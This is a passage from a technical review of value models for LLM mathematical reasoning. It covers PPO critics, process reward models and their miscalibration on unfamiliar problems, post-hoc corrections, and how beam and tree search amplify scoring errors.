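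The control experiments show that a classification loss alone is not enough. A critic with two classes, success and failure, averaged 15.5 per cent, although its coverage was 45.7. With 101 ranges, a target that put all its weight on one range gave 14.9 per cent, and one that divided the weight between the two nearest ranges gave 17.6. This 2.7-point difference is puzzling because the two targets are almost identical when every reward is 0 or 1 and λ is 1. It is also nearly as large as the whole reported gain. Either the details of the target matter a lot or single training runs vary by a few points.

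### Groups of small critics

A smaller critic would save memory. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could usefully guide a policy with 8 billion, but less well than a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics hardly helped, because both started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same data and so made nearly the same predictions.

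The benefit of averaging depends on how far the critics' errors differ. For two critics with error variance σ² and correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two critics halves the variance of their errors if those errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5 per cent if they have a correlation of 0.9. Liu and colleagues therefore train both critics on every problem, but give each one different responses. Splitting the data at random could leave one critic without examples of some problems, and they warn that the resulting disagreement between the critics can destabilize the policy.

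They report gains over ordinary PPO of more than 6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3 per cent with 8 and 14 billion. Peak memory fell by 20 per cent, and two critics worked about as well as larger groups. They also skip policy updates on the tokens where the critics agree most. In one test that reused each batch of data several times, skipping the 20 per cent of tokens with the closest agreement improved accuracy by about 6 points.

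Disagreement between critics might also indicate unfamiliar text, but agreement on such text is weak evidence of accuracy. Critics that share a pretrained model can make the same mistake on a prefix that neither has seen, and training them on different responses does not remove what they both learned in pretraining.

### Which critics faced unfamiliar prefixes

Yuan and colleagues report only how well the policy performed, as does *VAPO*. Liu and colleagues also rely mainly on the policy's scores, along with the values that the critics gave to certain patterns of reasoning. Li and colleagues checked their critic against Monte Carlo values, but on responses from its own policy. Their tests on unfamiliar tasks, such as logic puzzles and science questions, measure only the policy, as do similar tests by Wang and colleagues. The critic isn't used to write answers after training, so a good score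 on these tests doesn't show that it can judge unfamiliar text.

Two papers tested critics on problems outside the training data. Wang and colleagues found that, on AIME responses, the cumulative critic had a smaller average error than PPO's critic at every position they checked, though its error grew towards the end. They also had both critics score responses from the same policy, which neither had been trained with.

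*Start Classifying* used 7,680 prefixes from AIME 2024 and estimated the value of each from 256 continuations. The new critic's Brier score was 19.4 per cent lower than the ordinary critic's. For prefixes with a true value between 0 and 0.5, it was 59 per cent lower (0.121 compared with 0.296). The improvement on the remaining prefixes must therefore have been below 19 per cent, and the new critic may have done worse on them than the ordinary one.

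The critics' average predictions also show that the repair corrected the general level of the scores more than it improved the critic's ability to tell successful responses from failed ones. On AIME problems that the policy sometimes solved, the ordinary critic's advantages averaged +0.23 for successful responses and −0.60 for failed ones, which correspond to predictions of 0.77 and 0.60. The new critic's predictions averaged about 0.54 and 0.46. It no longer greatly overrated failed responses, but the gap between average predictions for successes and failures shrank from 0.18 to 0.08.

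Both tests show that a different output and loss can reduce errors on hard new problems. Neither compares familiar and unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty, so they can't show whether the remaining errors come from unfamiliar reasoning.

### Choosing between rollouts, a critic and neither

No single method suits all training runs. The papers on Value-Calibrated PPO, VAPO, sparse supervision, the cumulative critic and categorical critics compare their methods with GRPO or DAPO, but not with Monte Carlo rollouts. The choice between a repaired critic and rollouts therefore has to be based on how much compute each needs and what each can measure.

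| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions of a few hundred tokens with checkable answers | Monte Carlo rollouts | Unbiased step values at an affordable cost |
| Long responses, several attempts per problem | GRPO or a similar method | No critic to train, and credit for whole responses may be enough |
| Long responses, only one attempt per problem | A repaired critic | GRPO has no other attempts to compare |
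| Long responses in which single steps decide the outcome | Rollouts at a few chosen boundaries | No repaired critic has reliably identified such steps |
| Too little memory for a full-sized critic | GRPO or two small critics | Both need less memory than ordinary PPO |

The third row has direct support. With one response per problem, Wang and colleagues' cumulative critic raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics accuracy from 37.4 to 44.9 per cent, close to the 45.9 per cent it reached with eight. Even when a team can sample several responses per problem, repaired critics have beaten GRPO by 3 to 10 points in their developers' own experiments, so a team with spare memory has reason to try one after GRPO.

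A team that uses a critic should train it on observed rewards with λ = 1 and pretrain it on the starting policy, especially if its weights come from a reward model. For the policy's λ, Yuan and colleagues got much better results just below 1, while *Start Classifying* found that 1 worked best. A λ below 1 makes the policy's training depend on how the critic's predictions change from one step to the next, which is risky if nobody has checked those changes.

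Such a check is practical. Sampling 64 continuations at five evenly spaced points in each of 100 responses takes 32,000 continuations, averaging about half the length of a full response. This is as much text as roughly 30 training iterations generate with 512 responses each. The standard error of the measured change in value between two points would be at most 0.09, which is precise enough to show whether the critic's estimates change at steps that greatly raise or lower the chance of a correct solution.

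## Process reward models on unfamiliar problems, steps and models

A PPO critic keeps training on outputs from the policy it scores, but a process reward model (PRM) usually gets no further training after its developers release it. Other people then apply it to problems they choose and to solutions from models that may be newer than the PRM, so distribution shift is much more likely than in PPO. Even without any shift, PRMs can overrate prefixes because of how developers make the training labels.

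### What the labels mean

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used PRM800K, a set of human labels for about 712,000 steps in 98,000 solutions. These labels record whether a step is right, not whether a model could finish the solution from there. A process reward model that reproduced them perfectly would therefore still greatly overestimate the value of many partial solutions.

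Math-Shepherd, another PRM, was trained without human labels. Its labels came from sampling continuations after each step and checking their final answers. The online guide *Process Reward Models* describes two ways to turn the results into a label, both of which were tried for Math-Shepherd. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise.

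Soft labels are noisy, but on average they equal the value. Hard labels are systematically too high. With n continuations from a prefix of value p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True value of the prefix | Chance of the label "good", 8 continuations | Chance of the label "good", 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
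| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.99998 |

Hard labels mark a prefix as correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. A PRM trained on them with cross-entropy minimizes its expected loss by predicting the chance of this happening. With eight continuations, it would score a prefix 0.83 when the policy finishes correctly only one time in five. If true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average score would be 0.89 instead of 0.5. Sampling more continuations makes soft labels, which record the fraction that are correct, more accurate, but increases the overestimate from hard labels.

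One could in principle convert these scores back into values, since a higher value always gives a higher score, but all prefixes with values above 0.5 have target scores between 0.996 and 1. An error of 0.01 in the network's output can hide the difference between a value of 0.5 and one of 0.9. Hard labels are therefore better for training a PRM to detect hopeless prefixes than for training it to choose between promising ones.

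Most of the tests below use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. It was trained on labels for which sampled continuations and a language model judge agreed. Its score is therefore partly a judgement of the steps and partly an estimate of the chance of success.

### One score for six models

Even a perfect soft label is a value only for the model that wrote the continuations. Park and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They used PRM scores to decide how many complete solutions to sample for each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is

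N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

If each attempt at a problem has a probability p = 0.2 of success, a 99 per cent chance of at least one success requires 21 attempts. A PRM score of 0.83 for the same problem would lead to only three attempts, which have a 49 per cent chance of producing a success.

The PRM scored each problem before the model had written anything. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a limit of 64 attempts, the rule allotted an average of 1.04 attempts per problem on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. A single attempt is enough for the 99 per cent target only if the score is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have given such a score to at least 96 per cent of the MATH500 problems and about 75 per cent of the AIME problems.

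A score near 1 makes sense as a judgement of steps, because a solution with no steps contains no mistakes. But it is far too high as a probability of success, since the best of the six models solved 14 per cent of the AIME problems in one attempt.

The averages of 1.04 and 1.25 were also the same for all six models, although their accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 23 to 80 per cent. The PRM received the same problem text each time, so it could not have scored the models differently. Even a constant score of 0.51, halfway between the two extremes, would be almost 0.3 too high for the weakest model and almost 0.3 too low for the strongest.

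### Overestimation on familiar and harder problems

For their main measurement, Park and colleagues had each model write eight solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7. They cut each solution after every step and sampled eight continuations of each prefix from the same model. They tested three PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B and ReasonEval-7B, on MATH500 and on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the results for the Qwen PRM.

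| Model that wrote and completed the prefixes | MATH500: solved in one attempt, % | MATH500: calibration error | AIME: solved in one attempt, % | AIME: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 0.24 | 2.7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70 | 0.16 | 9.3 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80 | 0.10 | 8.9 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67 | 0.13 | 7.8 | 0.48 |
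| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76 | 0.11 | 14.1 | 0.51 |

Most of this error was overestimation. Scores above the Monte Carlo value accounted for 71 to 92 per cent of the squared error on MATH500 and 97 to 99 per cent on AIME. The calibration errors on AIME are therefore close to the average amount by which the scores exceeded the Monte Carlo value, about 0.24 to 0.51. This comparison can't show whether the excess was larger on AIME because the problems were harder or because they were less familiar.

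Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation is worse for weaker models. The MATH500 results support this, but the AIME results show the opposite. Llama-3.2-1B almost never succeeded on AIME, so an average excess of 0.24 means that its average score was also about 0.24. The PRM apparently gave low scores to many of its failing solutions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average score must have been above 0.5, although most solutions failed.

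The choice of measure affects this comparison too. Park and colleagues also report a calibration error that weights every range of scores equally, however few prefixes it contains. By this measure, Llama-3.2-1B has the largest error on AIME (0.49), and the two R1 models have the smallest (0.36 and 0.37). Few of Llama-3.2-1B's prefixes received high scores, but almost all of those that did had little chance of leading to a correct answer. The equally weighted measure is more relevant to someone who continues only from high-scoring prefixes.

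### Solutions from reasoning models

The R1 models are reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning, with checks, expressions of doubt and changes of plan, before they answer. Many PRMs learned from short, tidy solutions. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B could guide both reasoning models and other language models. At each step, the guided model wrote five candidates, each ending at a blank line, and the program kept the one that the PRM scored highest. The table shows percentage accuracy for a single attempt and under this guidance.

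| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
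| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

All twelve results for standard models improved, while eight of the nine for reasoning models got worse. The exception, a gain of 17.5 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, contradicts the paper's general statement that the PRM fails to help reasoning models. The eight losses are between 0.7 and 4.6 points, and a difference of two points on a benchmark of 500 problems can easily be chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the PRM does not help reasoning models than that it harms them.

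To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that predict the PRM's final score from the activity in one of its 28 layers. For standard models' text, the early layers contained almost no information about the score. For reasoning models' text, a probe on the second layer explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the score. Early layers mostly represent surface features of text, so the scores of reasoning models' steps seem closely tied to those features.

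Dontsov and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to identify these features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features out of a large set, here about 60 out of 32,768. Individual features often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a bracket or the word "remainder". They compared each feature's average activity on text from the two kinds of model and kept the 50 features that were most strongly and consistently more active on text from reasoning models. Ten of these responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical argument, and 40 to formatting such as spacing, special characters and punctuation.

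The figure of 80 per cent applies only to these 50 features. Both kinds of model solved the same sort of mathematics, so features that distinguish their texts were likely to concern style. A feature can also be active without affecting the score. Showing that formatting misleads the PRM would require switching these features off, or reformatting the same steps, and checking whether the choice between candidates improves. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) developed a stress test of the second kind, which changes the structure of the reasoning but keeps the final answer. They report that such changes can alter how PRM scores relate to correctness, and that the effect differs between PRMs.

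Another possible explanation for the losses is that a mistake matters less in a solution by a reasoning model, which may correct it later, so a PRM that penalizes every mistake could reject good prefixes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) addresses this by having a PRM predict the probability that each step breaks a sound solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. For example, if a solution is sound with probability 0.8 before a step, and the step has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.3, the probability that the solution is sound after the step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

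Length limits may also matter. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved only 54 per cent of MATH500 without guidance. Guo and colleagues got about the same result from a much smaller model in the same family when they limited it to 2,000 tokens. If many solutions were cut off by a token limit, a preference for longer steps would lower accuracy even if the steps were good.

The same PRM did help reasoning models when it scored complete solutions. Park and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 solutions, which raised accuracy on MATH500 from 67 to 82 per cent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 76 to 86 per cent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Some of this gain may come from rejecting unfinished solutions. But the PRM's scores do contain useful information about reasoning models' text, even if they work poorly for choosing the next step.

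ReasonEval-7B did much worse in the same test. Choosing the solution it scored highest out of 64 lowered the accuracy of the two models to 53 and 63 per cent, although it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 23 to 29 per cent. PRMs evidently differ in how well they handle an unfamiliar style.

### New subjects and PRMs that reason before scoring

Most PRMs are discriminative, meaning they read a step and directly output a number. A generative PRM writes out a check of the step before giving its verdict. Khalifa and colleagues built one, ThinkPRM, by fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 checks written by another language model. They kept only checks whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K on every step, which took about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a discriminative PRM from the same base model on all 712,000 labels.

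Khalifa and colleagues used two PRMs trained only on mathematics, ThinkPRM and a discriminative PRM, to choose among solutions in other subjects. ThinkPRM outperformed the discriminative PRM by 8 per cent on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 per cent on 200 programming problems. On the physics questions, the discriminative PRM performed much worse when it had 32 solutions to choose from. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also performed poorly on the programming problems.

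These results suggest that written reasoning helps a PRM transfer to new subjects, but the margins amount to no more than seven physics questions and nine programming problems. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a broader test that partly contradicts these results. It compares discriminative and generative models across 14 domains, with one version of each that scores every step and another that scores the complete solution. Generative PRMs were not competitive. Discriminative models did about equally well whether they scored steps or complete solutions, and generative models that scored complete solutions did best overall.

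Reasoning before scoring therefore helps in both papers, but scoring every step helps in only one. *Rethinking Reward Models* attributes the weakness of PRMs to noisy step labels outside mathematics and a risk of error that grows with the length of the solution. In a simplified case, a PRM that rejects a solution if it marks any step as bad, and wrongly marks 2 per cent of good steps as bad, will reject 18 per cent of correct ten-step solutions and 64 per cent of correct fifty-step solutions.

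Using a generative PRM during search has further drawbacks. It must generate a long check, often thousands of tokens, before each judgment. Khalifa and colleagues also found that its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and that after it labels one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to label the following steps incorrect. Its labels indicate whether steps are correct, so better transfer doesn't make its scores better estimates of value.

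### Quantile regression and adaptive budgets

One remedy for scores that are too high is to correct them afterwards. Standard methods do this with a function of the score alone. Temperature scaling divides the PRM's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into a probability. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed success rate for its range.

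Park and colleagues found that all three correction methods usually failed on AIME. If MATH prefixes with a score of 0.95 succeeded 80 per cent of the time and AIME prefixes with the same score succeeded 10 per cent of the time, a function that takes only the score as input would give both the same corrected value, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

Their own method therefore also uses the text. It adds a small number of trainable weights to the PRM and replaces its single output with three quantiles of the success rate. The 10 per cent quantile, for example, is a cautious estimate that should exceed the true rate for only one prefix in ten. For quantile level β, prediction r and measured success rate p, the training loss is

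β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

At β = 0.1, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, which pushes the prediction down. The training data came from 500 MATH training problems, with eight continuations per prefix, and each model that completed the prefixes had its own correction.

On AIME, which was not used in the fitting, the Qwen PRM's calibration error fell from between 0.24 and 0.51 to between 0.004 and 0.10. Low error is easy to achieve when almost every attempt fails, so these figures do not show that the correction worked better on AIME than on MATH500, where error fell to between 0.09 and 0.15. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected Brier score on AIME was 0.041. If the average success rate of its prefixes was close to its 2.7 per cent accuracy, always predicting 0 would have scored better, at about 0.027 or less.

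Still, the corrected PRM had to detect from the text that these problems were harder than most of its training problems. The correction transferred in that sense, even if the PRM did not separate better AIME prefixes from worse ones well.

Corrected scores made the adaptive budgets usable. With them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on MATH500 using an average of 15 attempts per problem. It reached 85.4 per cent with a fixed 64 attempts and 79.9 per cent with one attempt, which was the usual budget under the raw scores. The method made about four times as many attempts on the hardest problems as on the easiest.

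On AIME, the method used 91 to 100 per cent of the maximum budget, so it saved almost nothing. Compared with the fixed budget, accuracy was up to 9 points lower for one model and 7 points higher for another. With only 60 problems, differences of this size are weak evidence about the method's effect on accuracy.

Park and colleagues also prove that, with a perfect selector and no upper limit on attempts, the chance of finding a correct solution is at least C(1 − β), where β is the rate at which the cautious estimate is too high on held-out data. For C = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this minimum is 89 per cent. The proof requires the new prefixes to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so the guarantee does not cover new kinds of problem.

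### When a correction goes the wrong way

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, replaced the separate quantiles with a complete distribution. Separate quantile outputs can contradict each other, with the 60 per cent quantile below the 50 per cent one. Ma and colleagues prevented this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. They trained a network to convert PRM scores to measured success rates in this way, using the PRM's internal representation of each prefix. The network produces a single rising curve for each prefix, which gives any quantile without retraining.

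They fitted both corrections on MATH problems and tested them with three PRMs. The table shows the average change in the Brier score across six completing models, and a negative value means a smaller error.

| PRM | Problems | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH | −44% | −25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | −66% | −47% |
| ReasonEval-7B | MATH | −18% | −21% |
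| ReasonEval-7B | AIME | −44% | −36% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | MATH | −6% | +16% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | AIME | +52% | +62% |

The MATH rows include problems used for fitting, so the AIME rows are the better test. On AIME, both corrections helped two of the PRMs and made Math-Shepherd considerably worse.

The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B suggest why. On MATH problems, Math-Shepherd mostly underestimated this model, and underestimates made up 69 per cent of the squared error. A correction fitted on those problems would learn to raise the scores. On AIME, however, Math-Shepherd mostly overestimated the same model, so raising the scores increased the error, and the Brier score rose from 0.17 to 0.47 with optimal transport. The Qwen PRM overestimated on both sets, so a correction that lowered its scores helped on both.

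Even the successful corrections left large errors. After correction with optimal transport, the Qwen PRM's calibration error on AIME was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six models. The table doesn't show that optimal transport is better than Park and colleagues' method, because Ma and colleagues compared it with their own version of quantile regression, which trained only a new output layer. Their uncorrected scores also had larger errors than Park and colleagues' did.

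A correction fitted on familiar problems can't be trusted on new ones until it has been checked, most importantly for the direction of the error. The check requires some new problems with known answers. With one prefix from each of 100 problems, eight continuations per prefix and individual errors that typically vary by about 0.3, the average error would have a standard error of about 0.035. That is precise enough to detect a correction that pushes scores the wrong way.

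### Predicting when a score is reliable

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BetaPRM, which learns during ordinary PRM training to predict how far to trust each score. Its training labels are counts of successful continuations from a prefix, such as 12 out of 16. An ordinary PRM treats the resulting fraction, 0.75, as the exact target, although another 16 continuations might give 10 or 14 successes. BetaPRM instead predicts a distribution over the prefix's true value and learns to make the observed count probable under that distribution.

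This distribution is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with a mean μ that serves as the usual score and a concentration κ that determines how narrow it is. Its standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

With a mean of 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.22 at a concentration of 3 and 0.04 at a concentration of 99. A second term in the loss penalizes high concentration when the mean is far from the observed fraction.

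The method uses this uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling. It generates solutions in small batches and gives each solution a lower and an upper bound based on the uncertainty of its steps. It stops when the lower bound of the best solution is above the upper bounds of all the others. Otherwise it takes a strong competitor, cuts it before a step with a low or uncertain score, and samples new continuations from there. This used up to 33.57 per cent fewer tokens than always choosing the best of 16 solutions, and improved accuracy. The score itself also performed better when used to choose between complete solutions, by 3.37 points on average with one of the four base models.

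Like the score, the concentration is a learned output and can be wrong on unfamiliar text. Training lowers it where prefixes with similar representations in the network had widely differing success rates, but no term in the loss lowers it for prefixes unlike anything in the training data. A new style of reasoning could therefore get both a high score and a high concentration, and the program would stop early with a wrong answer. Saving tokens on a benchmark doesn't rule this out. A direct test would compare the concentration on familiar and unfamiliar prefixes of equal value and check whether it falls where the measured error grows.

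### Why recalibration cannot repair a wrong ranking

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression never reverse the order of a PRM's scores, so they can't put a better prefix ahead of a worse one that the PRM scored higher. Suppose a PRM scores prefix A 0.9 and prefix B 0.7, but their true values are 0.3 and 0.6. A correction of this kind might lower the scores to 0.5 and 0.4, which are much closer to the true values on average, but beam search would still continue from A. These methods can turn different scores into ties. They can also change which complete solution comes first when a program combines the scores of several steps.

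Corrections that use the text can in principle reverse the ranking of A and B, because the two may get different adjustments. When choosing the best of several complete solutions, Park and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, used corrected scores only to set the number of attempts and picked the winner by the original PRM scores. Ma and colleagues note that their method inherits the ranking quality of the underlying PRM.

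*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) tries to change how steps are ranked. It trains sparse autoencoders on a reward model, uses hand-labelled steps to find features that are more active in steps with undeservedly high scores, and removes their influence from the score. A step that scored well only because of such a feature can then fall behind a better one. The method needs labelled examples of a fault, so it offers little protection against faults nobody has noticed.

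Park and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B was less accurate on MATH500 when ReasonEval-7B chose among 64 attempts than when the model made a single attempt. Correcting only the number of attempts, which fell to 13 on average, raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent, still below that of a single attempt. Accuracy rose only because the PRM had fewer wrong solutions to choose from.

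## How search selects for value errors

A search program that picks the candidate with the highest score is subject to selection bias. More candidates give the program more chances to find a good prefix, but also more chances to find a bad one with an inflated score. Which effect is larger depends on where the search picks the highest-scoring candidate and which candidates the value model overrates.

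### Where each algorithm takes a maximum

In best-of-N, the policy writes N complete solutions independently and the program returns the one with the highest score. With a PRM, the program first combines each solution's step scores into one, for example by taking the last score, the lowest score or the product. The value model doesn't influence what the policy writes, because its scores are used only to choose among finished solutions.

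Step-level beam search makes a selection after every step. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests a version in which the policy writes K candidates for the first step and the program keeps the b prefixes with the highest scores. The policy then continues each of these in K/b ways, the program scores the K new prefixes, and this repeats until b solutions are complete. With b = 8 and K = 64, a ten-step solution takes ten selections, each of which permanently discards 56 prefixes.

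AlphaZero-style tree search comes from a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi, and it can return to prefixes that it left earlier. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, describe the version used for language models, which builds a tree of prefixes in repeated simulations:

1. Start from the current prefix and move down the tree. At each branch, take the step with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus. The bonus favours steps that the policy considers likely and that the search has seldom visited.
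2. At a prefix without branches, have the policy write several next steps and score them with the value model.
3. Average the resulting value into the estimate of every prefix on the path back to the start.

After a set number of simulations, the program chooses the next reasoning step, favouring those with the most visits. Averaging reduces the effect of a single wrong score. But step 1 of each simulation takes a maximum at every branch, so a branch with inflated scores gets more visits, and an underrated branch gets few of the visits that could raise its estimate.

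### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to write solutions. They trained OVMs on 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem, and PRMs on the Math-Shepherd data. For unfamiliar problems, they tested on one of MATH's five difficulty levels after leaving it out of training.

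They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated solution is correct. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, but beam search wrote eight candidates for every prefix it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text. The table shows beam search's coverage minus repeated sampling's for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

| Test problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
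|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search was ahead in every row with one solution and behind in every row with 32. Its deficit with the OVM grew steadily with difficulty, and leaving level 5 out of training increased that deficit from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

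Unfamiliarity can therefore explain at most 8.9 of the 32.8 points, because the rest of the deficit also appears when level 5 is in the training data. The 8.9 points could also come from the generator, whose training data lacked level 5 too. The generator probably produced fewer prefixes that could lead to a correct answer, which makes them harder to find regardless of the value model's training data. Testing both OVMs with the same generator would separate this effect from the value model's unfamiliarity. With the PRM, leaving out level 5 added only 1.3 points to the deficit.

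Coverage also favours varied solutions. Thirty-two independent attempts can try many approaches, while the 32 survivors of a beam search often share their early steps, so one early mistake can spoil them all. That variety can help someone with a proof checker or a reliable set of tests, who needs only one correct solution. If someone needs a single answer and can't check it, they can't use coverage directly, and the columns for one solution matter more. Beam search leads in those columns, but it generates about eight times as much text.

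### How valid prefixes disappear

To find out why beam search failed, Yu, Li and Wang examined the OVM's selections with b = 8 and K = 64. They completed every candidate prefix 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called a prefix valid if at least one completion was correct. In between 77 and 89 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and dataset, the search had valid prefixes at some step and discarded all of them. In the remaining failures, the generator had written no valid prefix at some step.

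These percentages alone don't show that the OVM chose badly. If only one of 64 prefixes is valid, a random choice of eight discards it 87.5 per cent of the time, and the failed selections were concentrated at steps where valid prefixes were rare. The definition of validity is also as loose as a hard PRM label, so many of the discarded valid prefixes may have had low values.

Two other tests are more informative. In the first, Yu, Li and Wang generated up to 256 candidates for the first step and checked whether the selected prefixes included a valid one. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a valid candidate, but the OVM and the PRM selected one only slightly more often, stopped improving or became worse. In the second, generating more candidates per step while still keeping eight did not raise the coverage of the complete search, and sometimes lowered it.

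They also replaced the OVM's choice with a random draw that slightly favoured high scores. At the weakest setting, a prefix scored 1 was only about 10 per cent more likely to be drawn than one scored 0. This nearly random draw kept at least one valid prefix more often than the OVM's choice did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on MATH level 5 when training had excluded that level.

### A formula for the widest useful search

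Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how many candidates a search can use before selection bias outweighs the benefit. They assume that exactly one of n candidate prefixes is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of each wrong one by Δ, and that every score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

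The chance that one noise term exceeds t standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2). The largest of n − 1 terms should be near the point where this chance is 1/(n − 1). Setting the two equal gives t = √(2 log(n − 1)), so the best wrong score is too high by about

σ√(2 log(n − 1)).

The correct prefix gets only one draw of noise, so its score has no such bias. Dalal and colleagues set the bias equal to Δ and solve for n, which gives the maximum useful pool:

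n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The result is about 3 candidates when Δ is σ, 8 when it is 2σ and 91 when it is 3σ. A modest improvement in the value model should therefore allow a much wider search.

The approximation overstates the bias for small pools. With seven wrong candidates it gives 1.97σ, but the expected maximum of seven normal draws is 1.35σ. With exact averages, the best wrong score overcomes a 2σ lead at about 28 candidates. Dalal and colleagues also describe their limit as cautious, because a real pool may contain several correct prefixes and beam search keeps more than one prefix.

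They tested two kinds of score on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, so selecting for low perplexity favours predictable wording. The other was the score a Math-Shepherd PRM gave the latest step. At width k, the search kept k prefixes and continued each in k ways, so it chose from k² candidates. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

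| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Searching by perplexity lowered Llama's average by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, while searching with the PRM raised averages by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The two losses are uncertain, since each is less than 1.5 times its standard error if the averages at widths 1 and 4 are independent. With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4, the widest setting tested, so the experiment found no point at which wider search became harmful.

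Dalal and colleagues interpret these results as showing a maximum useful width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. They inferred these widths from the accuracies and did not measure Δ or σ for either score, so the experiment shows that the quality of the score matters but does not test the formula's prediction. The PRM's gains also count against a simple link between unfamiliarity and harm, because Math-Shepherd's training data consisted of mathematics and most of the ten subjects were new to it.

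### Why equal noise is not enough

The formula gives the pool size at which the highest-scoring wrong candidate scores, on average, as high as the correct one. Dalal and colleagues expect search beyond this size to do worse than writing a single solution, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions.

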